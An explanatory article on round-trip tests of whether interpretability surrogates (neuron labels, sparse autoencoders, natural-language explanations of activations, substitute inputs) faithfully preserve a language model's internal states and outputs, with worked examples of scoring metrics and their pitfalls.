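# Round-trip tests of faithfulness for explanations of language models

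## Activations, neurons and the things that can stand in for them

A round-trip test checks an explanation of what happens inside a language model. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of these models, often explain an internal state by replacing it with something readable, such as a short label or a paragraph of English. This replacement is a surrogate. To test the surrogate, they turn it back into a form the model can use and compare the result with the original. If the two are very different, the surrogate lost information. A translator might check a French contract in a similar way, by having a colleague put it back into English without seeing the source.

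A good result on a round-trip test is harder to interpret than a bad one. It may mean that the test recovered the list of numbers inside the model almost exactly, that one unit of the model and the model's output behaved as before, or that the explanation is true. Most readers want to know whether the explanation is true, but that does not follow from either of the other two. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some knowledge of how a model turns a text into a prediction.

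### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the fragment "So long and thanks for", and we can use the same five words to trace the whole path from input to probabilities.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most common English words are single tokens, so the fragment becomes five tokens. The model then uses each number to look up a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model learned in training and uses as its starting representation of the token. The word "thanks" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the model also adds information about its position.

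From here on, each of the five positions has its own running vector, the residual stream. The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes this vector through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more in the count that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in an earlier draft of their textbook. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions; the feedforward part, also called the MLP, works on each position separately. Both read the stream, compute something and add the result back in. After layer ℓ, then, the vector at a given position is a running sum:

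h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything the attention and feedforward parts of layers 1 to ℓ have added)

where h_0 is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. By the top of the stack, the vector at "for" has taken in material from the four words before it, and it usually has more to do with the word that comes next than with "for" itself. So nobody can check an account of that vector simply by looking at the word it sits on.

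Neurons sit inside the feedforward part. A neuron multiplies each number in the incoming vector by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. In the original transformer that function was ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a toy stream is (0.5, −1, 2) and a neuron has weights (1, 0, 0.5) and constant −0.2, the total is 0.5 + 0 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the neuron's value is 1.3. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its value is positive. The layer then multiplies a fixed vector belonging to that neuron by this value and adds the result to the stream, which is how one neuron can affect what the model predicts. The original transformer had 512 numbers in its stream and 2,048 neurons in each feedforward part.

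The word "activation" can mean either the single number that a neuron produces or the whole vector that a layer produces. How an explanation can be tested depends heavily on which of the two it describes.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "for" by another large table, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" gets .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. This next-token distribution is the model's output. To write text, the model draws a token from the distribution, appends it and runs again on the longer text.

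KL divergence is one of two common measures of how much altering a model's internals changes its output probabilities. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of each token's original probability divided by its new one, then averaging these logarithms with the original probabilities as weights. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the probabilities of "all" and "the" and leaving the rest unchanged would give a KL divergence of about 0.03 (in natural logarithms).

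Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text (Hashimoto, 2024). If the next token is "all", the loss at this position is 0.82 before the swap and 1.11 after it.

The measures can disagree. If the text had continued with "the", the same swap would have lowered the loss, even though the output would have changed by the same amount. An unchanged or lower loss is therefore weak evidence that the model is doing what it did before.

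### Why the numbers are hard to read

Sometimes a neuron is easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an easy case, a neuron whose value would be large whenever the word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and which would push the output toward or away from blue-related content when someone turns it up or down. Both conditions matter, because a neuron could respond to "blue" without affecting the output.

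Most neurons in large language models don't seem to be like this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires on the names of cities in some contexts and on dates, pieces of program code or other proper names in others. Researchers call this polysemanticity. The label "city names" would be right about that neuron only some of the time, and a test that used only travel writing would not reveal that the label is incomplete.

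The leading explanation for this is superposition, in which the model represents more features (roughly, reusable pieces of information) than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks trained on synthetic data, including a case with five features and only two dimensions. Sharing works as long as each feature is rare, because features that use the same neurons then seldom occur together. It is less certain that superposition is the right explanation for large models. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

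A residual-stream vector is harder to interpret than a neuron because its individual entries need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, which would change the entries but not the model's behaviour. This doesn't work inside the feedforward part, because the ReLU acts on each entry separately, which is why it makes sense to try to label neurons. For the stream, the best hope is to find meaningful directions, which are particular mixtures of entries. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so there are many directions to consider.

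Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that people have no word for. A surrogate written in English would have to leave those concepts out or describe them badly.

### Four surrogates

The least invasive option is to replace the input and leave the internal state alone. Suppose a neuron fires on "The tenant shall pay the landlord on the first day of each month", and someone shortens this to "tenant pays landlord monthly". If the neuron fires just as strongly on the short text, it did not depend on what the shortening dropped. A shortened text in ordinary words can go straight into the model, but a more heavily compressed one needs decoding first.

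A label describes one neuron across many texts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical examples. To produce a label, researchers usually collect the passages on which the neuron's value is highest and ask a language model what they have in common. Labelling every neuron by hand is impractical because even OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 of them. To complete the round trip, a language model reads the label together with a new text and predicts the neuron's value at each token. The prediction therefore depends not only on the label but also on the text and on how the predicting model interprets the label, such as what it counts as a legal clause.

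For a whole vector, researchers can use a sparse code. The idea is that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of directions,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, each α is a weight, and nearly all the weights are zero. An invented example: the vector at "for" in the fragment above might become 2.1 times direction 812, plus 0.7 times direction 20,417, plus a dozen smaller terms. Anyone can reverse this by doing the addition. The usual tool for finding the dictionary and the weights is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from a small number of active directions.

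Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in that training requires the directions to mean anything to a person. Someone assigns the meaning afterwards, for example by looking at what activates direction 812 and labelling it "farewells". A readable sparse code therefore involves two surrogates, because the directions stand in for the activation and the labels stand in for the directions. If the directions sum accurately to the activation, that is no evidence that the label "farewells" is right.

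A single activation can also be explained in English without a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and had a language model turn that vector into text. The text was a few short paragraphs describing playful verse, with "rabbit" as the expected rhyme. Another model then produces a vector from those paragraphs alone, and the test measures how close this vector is to the original. Together, the two models form a natural language autoencoder. Each explanation only has to describe the activation at one position in one text, whereas a neuron label has to hold across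 thousands of texts.

### Faithful and plausible

The rabbit explanation satisfies readers because it is specific and fits what a person would be thinking about at that point in the poem, but this doesn't show that it describes what the model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

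Testing whether explanations help people doesn't show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights input words as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation they saw was false.

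Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is right, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, there is no reference set of correct explanations to train or test against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can yield different verdicts.

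The round trip is one such proxy, and it is appealing because it needs no answer key. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public account of the method, gives this reason for it. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. But researchers have its exact values, so they can test whether the activation can be recovered from the description, and a computer can run that test millions of times.

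That substitution is reasonable, but when the comparison is between outputs, it relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is fairly safe to assume that the same reasoning produces the same predictions, so if the output changes after the round trip, the surrogate has failed to preserve something that affected it. It is doubtful that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, since two quite different procedures can give the same answers on every text anyone tries.

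Comparing vectors has a similar weakness, which is Šekrst and Geld's central complaint. A text can contain enough information to pick out the right activation without describing it correctly, just as a catalogue number can identify a painting without describing what it shows.

Nor should anyone expect a perfect score. An explanation is an approximation and leaves things out by design, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks and even between inputs. How much has to come back depends on what the explanation is for, and on which stretch of the model the test actually exercises. That stretch differs a good deal from one surrogate to the next:

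| Surrogate | Encoding | Decoding | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute input text | Original text → shorter or different text | Surrogate → tokens the model can read | The whole model, from the first layer |
| Label for a neuron | One neuron's values on many texts → short phrase | Phrase and a text → predicted value at each token | Nothing, if the test only compares values; otherwise the model from that neuron onward, with the predictions in place |
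| Sparse code | One activation vector → a few weighted directions | Weighted sum → vector | The rest of the model, with the rebuilt vector in place |
| English explanation | One activation vector → a few paragraphs | Paragraphs → vector, by way of a second model | Nothing, if the test only compares vectors; otherwise the rest of the model, with the rebuilt vector in place |

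## How to set up and score a round trip

For any surrogate, the tester first chooses a place in the model and a set of texts, then records what the model computes there before changing anything. Comparing the results afterwards is harder, because a reconstruction can match the original vector well but reproduce a neuron's activation or the model's output poorly.

### Choosing the layer, the position and the texts

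Information that is easy to find at one layer or position in a model may be hard to find at another. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained natural language autoencoders only on activations from layer 24 of the open model Qwen3-8B, then tested them on copies of the model that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the explanations revealed the word more reliably when the activation came from an early layer than when it came from layer 24. The explanations also mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. A tester who sampled random positions at layer 24 might well have concluded that the word was barely represented in the model.

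Within a layer, the experimenter can test either the residual stream or the output of a single attention or feedforward part. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied a large release of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, found that putting reconstructions into the residual stream consistently raised the model's loss more than putting them into the output of one part. It conjectures that this is because any one part adds only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in the stream. A small rise in loss is therefore a more impressive result for the stream than for a single feedforward part.

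The texts should not have been used to train the surrogate or write the label. They should include the behaviour that the explanation is about, because an average over ordinary text can conceal damage to one task. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a new way of training sparse autoencoders with the usual one on GPT-2 small. On 2,048 passages of web text, the new method's reconstructions disturbed the output slightly less, with a KL divergence 1 to 3 percent lower. Deshpande then tried 2,048 prompts of a kind in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives someone an apple, and the model has to supply the name "John". On these prompts, the new method's accuracy was slightly lower in all three pairs of training runs, by 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points.

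### Running the model twice

At each chosen position in the first run, the tester saves the vector h, the value of each neuron of interest, and the next-token distribution. The encoder then turns h into the surrogate, and the decoder turns the surrogate into a new vector, ĥ.

The decoder must receive only the surrogate, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, scale every activation to length one before training, so their reconstructions recover only a direction. A reconstruction needs a length before it can be put back into the model, and if that length is copied from the original activation, one number has bypassed the explanation. This leak is minor, but a write-up should mention it.

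Some encoders are also random. The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder samples its text, so the same activation can get a different explanation each time. It makes sense to average scores over several samples when judging the method, but judging a single explanation requires that explanation's own score.

In the second run, the model processes the same text again, but at the chosen layer the tester replaces h with ĥ and lets the remaining layers continue from there. This is called splicing. (With a substitute text, the second run starts from the new text and nothing is replaced.) Splicing at a single position is a less demanding test than splicing at every position, because attention in the later layers can bring in much of the missing information from unmodified positions. Results from papers that differ on this point therefore don't measure the same thing.

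Splicing h itself back in is a useful check before trying any reconstruction. The output should not change, apart from rounding. If it does, the splicing code has a bug and the other scores are meaningless.

### Scoring the vector

The error is the difference between the two vectors, e = ĥ − h. The squared error, ‖e‖², is the sum of its squared entries, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared error over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this definition, but *VASAE* (2026), which proposes a way of naming the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, also divides by the number of entries in the vector. For a stream with 4,096 entries, that makes the MSE 4,096 times smaller for the same reconstructions.

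Even with a fixed convention, MSE depends on how large the activations are, and that varies between models and layers. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) deals with this by comparing the reconstructions with a crude guess, the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖ĥ − h‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If the reconstructions have an MSE of 0.3 and guessing the mean has an MSE of 1.0, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstructions have an FVE of 1, guessing the mean has an FVE of 0, and reconstructions worse than the mean have a negative FVE. Some papers report 1 − FVE, the fraction of variance unexplained.

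Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two vectors:

cosine = (h · ĥ) / (‖h‖ ‖ĥ‖)

Here h · ĥ means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. When both vectors have length one, the squared error is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the two scores rank reconstructions the same way. Otherwise the rankings can differ, because the cosine doesn't depend on length. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes how a common training penalty makes sparse autoencoders return vectors that are too short. In the paper's simplest illustration, the autoencoder returns 1/2 where it should return 1, but the cosine is still 1.

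FVE can also mislead, and one problem is in how it is calculated. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead of the squared error in the formula above. A constant has no variance, so if every reconstruction were off by the same vector, this version of FVE would be a perfect 1 even though the model would get the wrong input every time.

A more serious trap is that a single direction can dominate the score. In many models, a few activations, often at the first token of a text, are enormous, and almost all of the variance then lies along one direction. Suppose that this direction has 99% of the variance and comes back perfectly. A reconstruction that loses half of everything else still has an FVE of 0.995. In general, if the dominant direction has a share s of the variance and comes back almost exactly, then

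unexplained fraction outside that direction ≈ (1 − FVE) / (1 − s)

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this approximation held to within 0.2% in the models they measured. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, reconstructions explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Leaving out the first token is a popular remedy, but it only works for some models. It cut the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the share in Qwen-2.5-7B stayed at 99.7%. It is safer to remove the direction from both vectors and compute a second FVE on what remains.

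### What an error does to a neuron

All of these vector scores treat the error as a distance or an angle. A neuron is more selective. With weights w and constant b, its total before the ReLU is w · h + b. After the splice, the total is

w · ĥ + b = w · (h + e) + b = (w · h + b) + w · e

So the neuron's input changes by exactly w · e. This equals ‖w‖ ‖e‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the neuron's weights and the error. An error of a given length can therefore raise or lower the input by as much as ‖w‖ ‖e‖, depending on its direction. An error perpendicular to w has no effect on the neuron, however large it is.

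An invented example shows how badly this can mislead someone who looks only at the vector. Let h = (10, 0, 0, 1), and let the neuron compute max(0, 3·h₄ − 2), where h₄ is the fourth entry. Its weights are (0, 0, 0, 3), its constant is −2, and its value is 3 − 2 = 1. Now compare two reconstructions:

| | Vector | Squared error | Cosine with h | w · e | Neuron's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
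| Reconstruction A | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.995 | −3 | 0 |
| Reconstruction B | (10, 2, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.981 | 0 | 1 |

A scores better on both vector measures, with a quarter of B's squared error and a higher cosine, but it reduces the neuron's activation to zero, while B keeps it at exactly 1.

B is worse for some other neurons. A neuron with weights (0, 3, 0, 0) and constant −2 is off for the original vector, but B would switch it on with a value of 4. The better reconstruction depends on which neurons the explanation is about, so no score computed from the vectors alone can determine which one is better. Deshpande proves a related result about simple linear predictors. Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and equally sparse codes, yet each can preserve some prediction better than the other does. The proof allows the predictors to adapt to each reconstruction. A neuron's weights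 can't adapt, so if anything the problem is worse inside a working model.

The formula is exact for a neuron that takes the spliced vector as its direct input. Most current models rescale the stream before each feedforward part, and in those models h and e must be the vectors after rescaling. Some errors don't change a ReLU neuron's output. For example, if the neuron's total was −5 and the error adds 3, the neuron stays off. Neurons in later layers receive the error only after other layers have transformed it, so the only way to find out how it affects them is to re-run the model.

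Something similar holds for the output, at least when errors are small. Each entry of the loss gradient g is the rate at which the loss rises as the matching entry of h rises, so a small error e changes the loss by about g · e. *ScopeSAE* (2026) measured the average absolute cosine between this gradient and the part of each activation that a sparse autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. It was 0.010, compared with about 0.018 expected for a random direction and 0.033 for the activation itself. The autoencoder's errors were mostly in directions that hardly affected the next token, so its squared error made it look worse than it was.

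Larger errors also do more harm in some directions than in others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures sensitivity as the smallest angle through which one must turn the vector at an early layer before the response near the top of the model crosses a threshold. That angle depends on the direction of the turn. Below the threshold, the later layers absorb much of the error.

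To score a neuron over many tokens, one can take the average absolute difference between its original and reconstructed values, and the correlation between them. It's best to report both, because the correlation is still 1 if every value is halved. The average error can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires on one token in a thousand, always with a value of 1, a reconstruction that is always 0 has an average error of only 0.001. So it's best to also report the error separately for tokens where the neuron originally fired and tokens where it didn't, since firing where it used to be silent is also a failure.

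### Scoring the output

The most direct measure of whether the round trip preserved the model's output is the KL divergence from the original next-token distribution to the new one, averaged over tokens.

Many papers instead report the change in cross-entropy loss, but the loss can fall even when the output has changed. *ScopeSAE* includes cases where splicing in a reconstruction lowered the loss. Averaging across tokens can also hide changes, because a rise in loss on one token can cancel a fall on another.

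A raw change in loss is also hard to interpret. Is a rise of 0.3 a lot? The usual answer is to compare it with the damage from removing the activation altogether, which gives the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (loss after deletion − original loss)

"Deletion" can be defined in several ways, and the same reconstruction can score very differently depending on the definition. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the spliced loss is 3.3. If deletion means setting the activation to zero, and this raises the loss to 12.0, then the loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/9.0, or 97%. If deletion means replacing the activation with its mean, and this raises the loss to 5.0, then the loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/2.0, or 85%.

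Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the activation to zero, as does *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders; *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the mean. Zero is an especially generous baseline for the residual stream, because zeroing the stream erases everything the earlier layers computed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this about their own result in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their largest autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero convention, but the spliced model's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

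Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that the choice of replacement matters because replacing an activation deletes the information that was there and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. A vector of zeros can mislead later layers, which may never have received such an input in training or may respond to it as they would to some quite different text. A replacement drawn from another text has the same problem, since it brings that text's information with it.

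Their remedy is to search for the constant vector that does the least damage, reasoning that any damage beyond this must come from spoofing. They tested it on individual attention heads and feedforward blocks of GPT-2 small, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as a value from another prompt. So most of the damage measured with the usual baselines did not come from losing information. If the best constant in the invented example gave a loss of 4.0, the loss recovered would fall again, to 70%.

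If the write-up gives the original loss, the spliced loss and the loss under each kind of deletion, readers can calculate whichever percentage they prefer, so researchers don't have to choose a single convention.

### Is the score better than chance?

The FVE already uses the mean activation as a baseline, but that baseline is easy to beat. For a text explanation, the recent input is a more demanding baseline. Bazzani and Mossing point out that an explanation that repeated the preceding text word for word would also satisfy the training objective.

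Comparing a reconstruction with activations from other texts is also useful. Suppose that the first entry in the invented example is 10 on every text, and that a different text has the activation (10, 1, 0, 0). Reconstruction A has a cosine of 0.995 with both this activation and the one it was supposed to match, so its high score came entirely from the entry that all texts share.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, builds this comparison into the score. The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that belong to other examples, and the rescaled score is

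(cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

A cosine of 0.9 with a floor of 0.6 becomes 0.75, and a reconstruction that fits its own activation no better than it fits other activations scores 0. If the mismatched examples come from unrelated texts, an explanation can score above the floor just by getting the topic right. Taking them from elsewhere in the same document makes the test stricter, because the topic no longer helps.

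The natural baseline for the output is a random error of the same size. The tester draws a random direction, scales it to the length of e, adds it to h and re-runs the model. If the real reconstruction changes the output more than the random error does, its error lies disproportionately in directions that the model uses.

The comparison depends on how one draws the random direction. Early work treated all directions as equally likely and found that sparse autoencoder reconstructions changed the output far more than random errors of equal length, which seemed alarming. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens and got the same result. But real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, so a uniformly random error mostly points in directions where activations vary little.

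They therefore tried two fairer baselines. One used the difference between two real activations from other texts, and the other used the difference between two artificial vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. With either baseline, the gap mostly closed, and at layer 6 it nearly disappeared, though the result varied considerably between layers. They also warn against moving h toward some other activation, because this subtracts part of h and so partly measures the effect of deletion. It changed the output more than the baselines that left h out of the calculation.

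Compared with the fairer baselines, the errors in the reconstructions look about as harmful as their size would suggest. A tester who used only the uniform baseline would have concluded that the reconstructions had some unusual flaw.

### Encoding the result a second time

A different check leaves the original vector out of the comparison. One encodes h, decodes the code into ĥ, encodes ĥ, and sees whether the same code comes out. In symbols, with E for the encoder and D for the decoder, the condition is

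E(D(E(h))) = E(h)

This check can succeed even when the code contains no information about h. Suppose an encoder gives every input the same code, the sentence "This is some text." The decoder turns that sentence into a vector, and the encoder turns the vector back into the same sentence, so the check succeeds every time.

Less absurd encoders can pass in the same way. Suppose an encoder keeps only the first entry of the invented vector (10, 0, 0, 1), and the decoder fills in zeros for the rest. The code is 10, the decoder returns (10, 0, 0, 0), and encoding that gives 10 again. The decoded vector is Reconstruction A, which silenced the neuron. Similarly, an encoder that records only a text's topic can give the same topic on every round trip, whatever else it drops.

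The condition does have a legitimate use in showing that repeating a round trip won't change its output. *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation* (2026) proves that if the condition holds for every input, a second round trip returns exactly what the first one did, although that output can be far from the original.

Failing the check also proves little when the encoder is random, because a verbalizer that samples its text will rarely write the same paragraph twice, even for an identical activation.

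### When a better vector gives a worse output

If the reconstructed vector exactly matches the original at every position where the tester replaces it, the model's output stays the same. But a closer reconstruction doesn't always produce an output closer to the original. This follows from the w · e argument, and there are now several examples in real models.

One example comes from work on sparse attention, which saves computation by skipping most of the earlier positions. *Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity* (2026) examined methods that estimate the skipped positions' contribution. Two of them brought a layer's output closer to that of full attention but moved the model's final distribution further from the original. Restoring the exact output at the same layer did improve the final distribution, so the problem was the approximation, not the decision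 to correct that layer. The paper does not estimate how common such cases are.

A less accurate reconstruction can also preserve the model's predictions better. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to imitate what a feedforward layer computes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with a simpler replacement, which keeps some of the layer's own neurons and applies a trained linear correction to their combined output. The simpler replacement reproduced the layer's output vector substantially less accurately but kept the model's predictions closer to the original, as measured by KL divergence.

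*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) compares the two goals most directly. It studies how a user's opinion affects a model's reasoning, using Scruples, a collection of posts in which people describe an ethically messy situation and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers turned each post into two prompts, one neutral and one with an added remark that the user thinks the post's author is in the wrong, and generated a response to each. They then ran the model on the same response under both prompts and compared the next-token distributions at every point in the response.

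Next they trained a small network to make the model behave under one prompt as it would have under the other. The network sits just after the middle layer and adds a correction to the residual stream. They trained one version to match the activations that the other prompt would have produced at that layer, by squared error, and another to match the final next-token distributions, by KL divergence. To score the output, they used a measure built like loss recovered:

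KL recovery = 1 − (KL divergence with the correction) / (KL divergence without it)

Training on activations rebuilt the target vectors better at the middle layer, as intended. But on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the activation-trained version recovered only 20.4% of the difference in output, while the version trained on the output recovered 47.8%. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, the activation-trained version's recovery could be negative, meaning the correction left the model further from the target behaviour than no correction would have.

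This experiment doesn't test an explanation, because nothing readable replaces the activation and the target is what the model would have done under a different prompt. The change of prompt probably makes the result more dramatic than it would be in a round trip. Only one prompt contains the added remark, so later layers can attend to it only in that case, and even a perfect match at the remaining positions might not reproduce the target output. Im and colleagues also applied the activation-trained corrections only from the final question onward, while the output-trained version could alter every position.

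The gap between 20.4% and 47.8% is therefore a poor guide to how large the gap would be for a sparse code or a paragraph of English. It does show that training can improve the match at one layer while making the output worse, and that someone watching only the reconstruction loss would mistake this for progress.

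## Substitute inputs: does the neuron still fire when the text is decoded and run again?

When the surrogate is itself a text, the tester can simply compare the neuron's value on the new text x′ with its value on the original text x:

preservation ratio = a(x′) / a(x)

If a neuron has a value of 4 on the sentence about the tenant and the landlord, and a value of 3 on "tenant pays landlord monthly", the ratio is 0.75. The main difficulties are converting the surrogate into tokens and deciding what to compare the ratio with.

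### Inputs optimized to excite a neuron

To find out what a neuron in an image model responds to, researchers often start from noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. They use gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves every number in the input a small step in the direction that raises the neuron's value. Words can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can, because there are no words between "green" and "red". Researchers can run gradient ascent on a word's embedding instead, but the resulting vector usually doesn't match the embedding of any word.

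Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on Imaginet, a small recurrent network that they trained on image captions. On average, the optimized vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the embedding of the closest real word. When they replaced each vector with that word, the resulting phrases activated the neurons less strongly than phrases found by searching the captions.

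Their remedies all optimize a set of weights over the vocabulary, so that each position in the input holds a mixture of real word embeddings. Without constraints, the weights can become huge or negative. A softmax prevents this, but the best mixture may still be spread over dozens of words, which is nothing like the inputs the network had in training. The version that worked adds random noise g and divides by a temperature τ:

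p = softmax((log p₀ + g) / τ)

Here p₀ holds the softmax weights. As τ falls during the search, nearly all the weight moves onto one word, so discarding the rest of the mixture changes little. This is the Gumbel-softmax trick, the only method whose decoded phrases excited the neurons more than the captions did. For a neuron that helps predict the word "race", the best caption fragment was "finish line at a horse", with a value of 9.45. The optimized phrase, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32 and showed that the neuron also responds to motorbikes.

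The method worked much less well on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, started from sentences that already excited a neuron and often ended with a lower activation. In one run, the word that would have excited the neuron most in that sentence was "hands", but the search gave it almost no weight while the temperature was high and couldn't return to it later. In another case, the strongest word was "for", and none of the words with similar embeddings had much effect on the neuron. When a neuron responds to one exact word, gradient ascent may have no gradient to follow toward it.

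Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how much activation is lost when an optimized input is replaced with a real word. They optimized an unconstrained one-word input vector for each of 924 neurons, and also tried every word in BERT's vocabulary on each neuron. (What they call neurons are entries in the vector that a layer outputs, not units inside the feedforward part.) The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, against 1.28 for the best real word, so replacing the vector with a real word preserves at most about 3% of the activation. The usual method, which picks the word nearest to the optimized vector, does even worse, because for 99.7% of the neurons that word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

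Baeumel and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they take this as strong evidence that words are unfaithful explanations of single neurons. BERT never receives anything like the optimized vectors in normal use, and they may be adversarial inputs, a possibility the researchers raise. If they are, a neuron's response to them reveals little about what it does with text. The same method did recover words from larger groups of neurons. When the researchers picked the 250 neurons that a word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimized one input for all of them together, the word closest to that input was the original word 67% of the time.

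Later methods avoid the conversion by searching over real tokens from the start. In Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method first used to attack chatbots, the gradient only suggests which replacement tokens might help. The algorithm then tries a sample of them in the actual model and keeps the best. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended it to look for prompts that excite a neuron and also read like ordinary text. Their objective is

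a(t) − λ × (cross-entropy loss of the prompt t)

where a larger λ demands more predictable text. The algorithm maintains eight prompts with different values of λ, because nobody knows in advance how much fluency a given neuron allows.

Thompson and colleagues ran this search on Pythia-12B, an open model. One neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and they found that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple". Finding that misspelling in real text would take a large dataset. When the generated text was about as predictable as ordinary text, the search reached values 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of real text.

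Requiring fluency lowers the highest value the search finds far more for some neurons than for others. In single runs on six neurons, the best prompt with a perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) below 100 reached between 6% and 84% of the highest value found at any perplexity. The highest value also varied by chance, from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on the "example" neuron, so a single run that finds only low values is weak evidence that a neuron has no strong trigger.

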